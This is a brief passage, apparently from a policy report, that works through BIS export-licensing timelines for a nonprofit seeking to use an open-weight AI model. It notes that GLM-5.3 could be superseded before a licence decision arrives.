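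If the nonprofit asks for a classification on 1 January 2027 and then an advisory opinion, and BIS takes the full time allowed for both, the nonprofit can apply for a licence on 14 February. It would have a decision by 15 May under the 90-day limit, or by 12 September if it waited 210 days. GLM-5.3 could be out of date by then. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June 2026, but Z.ai announced its successor in August.
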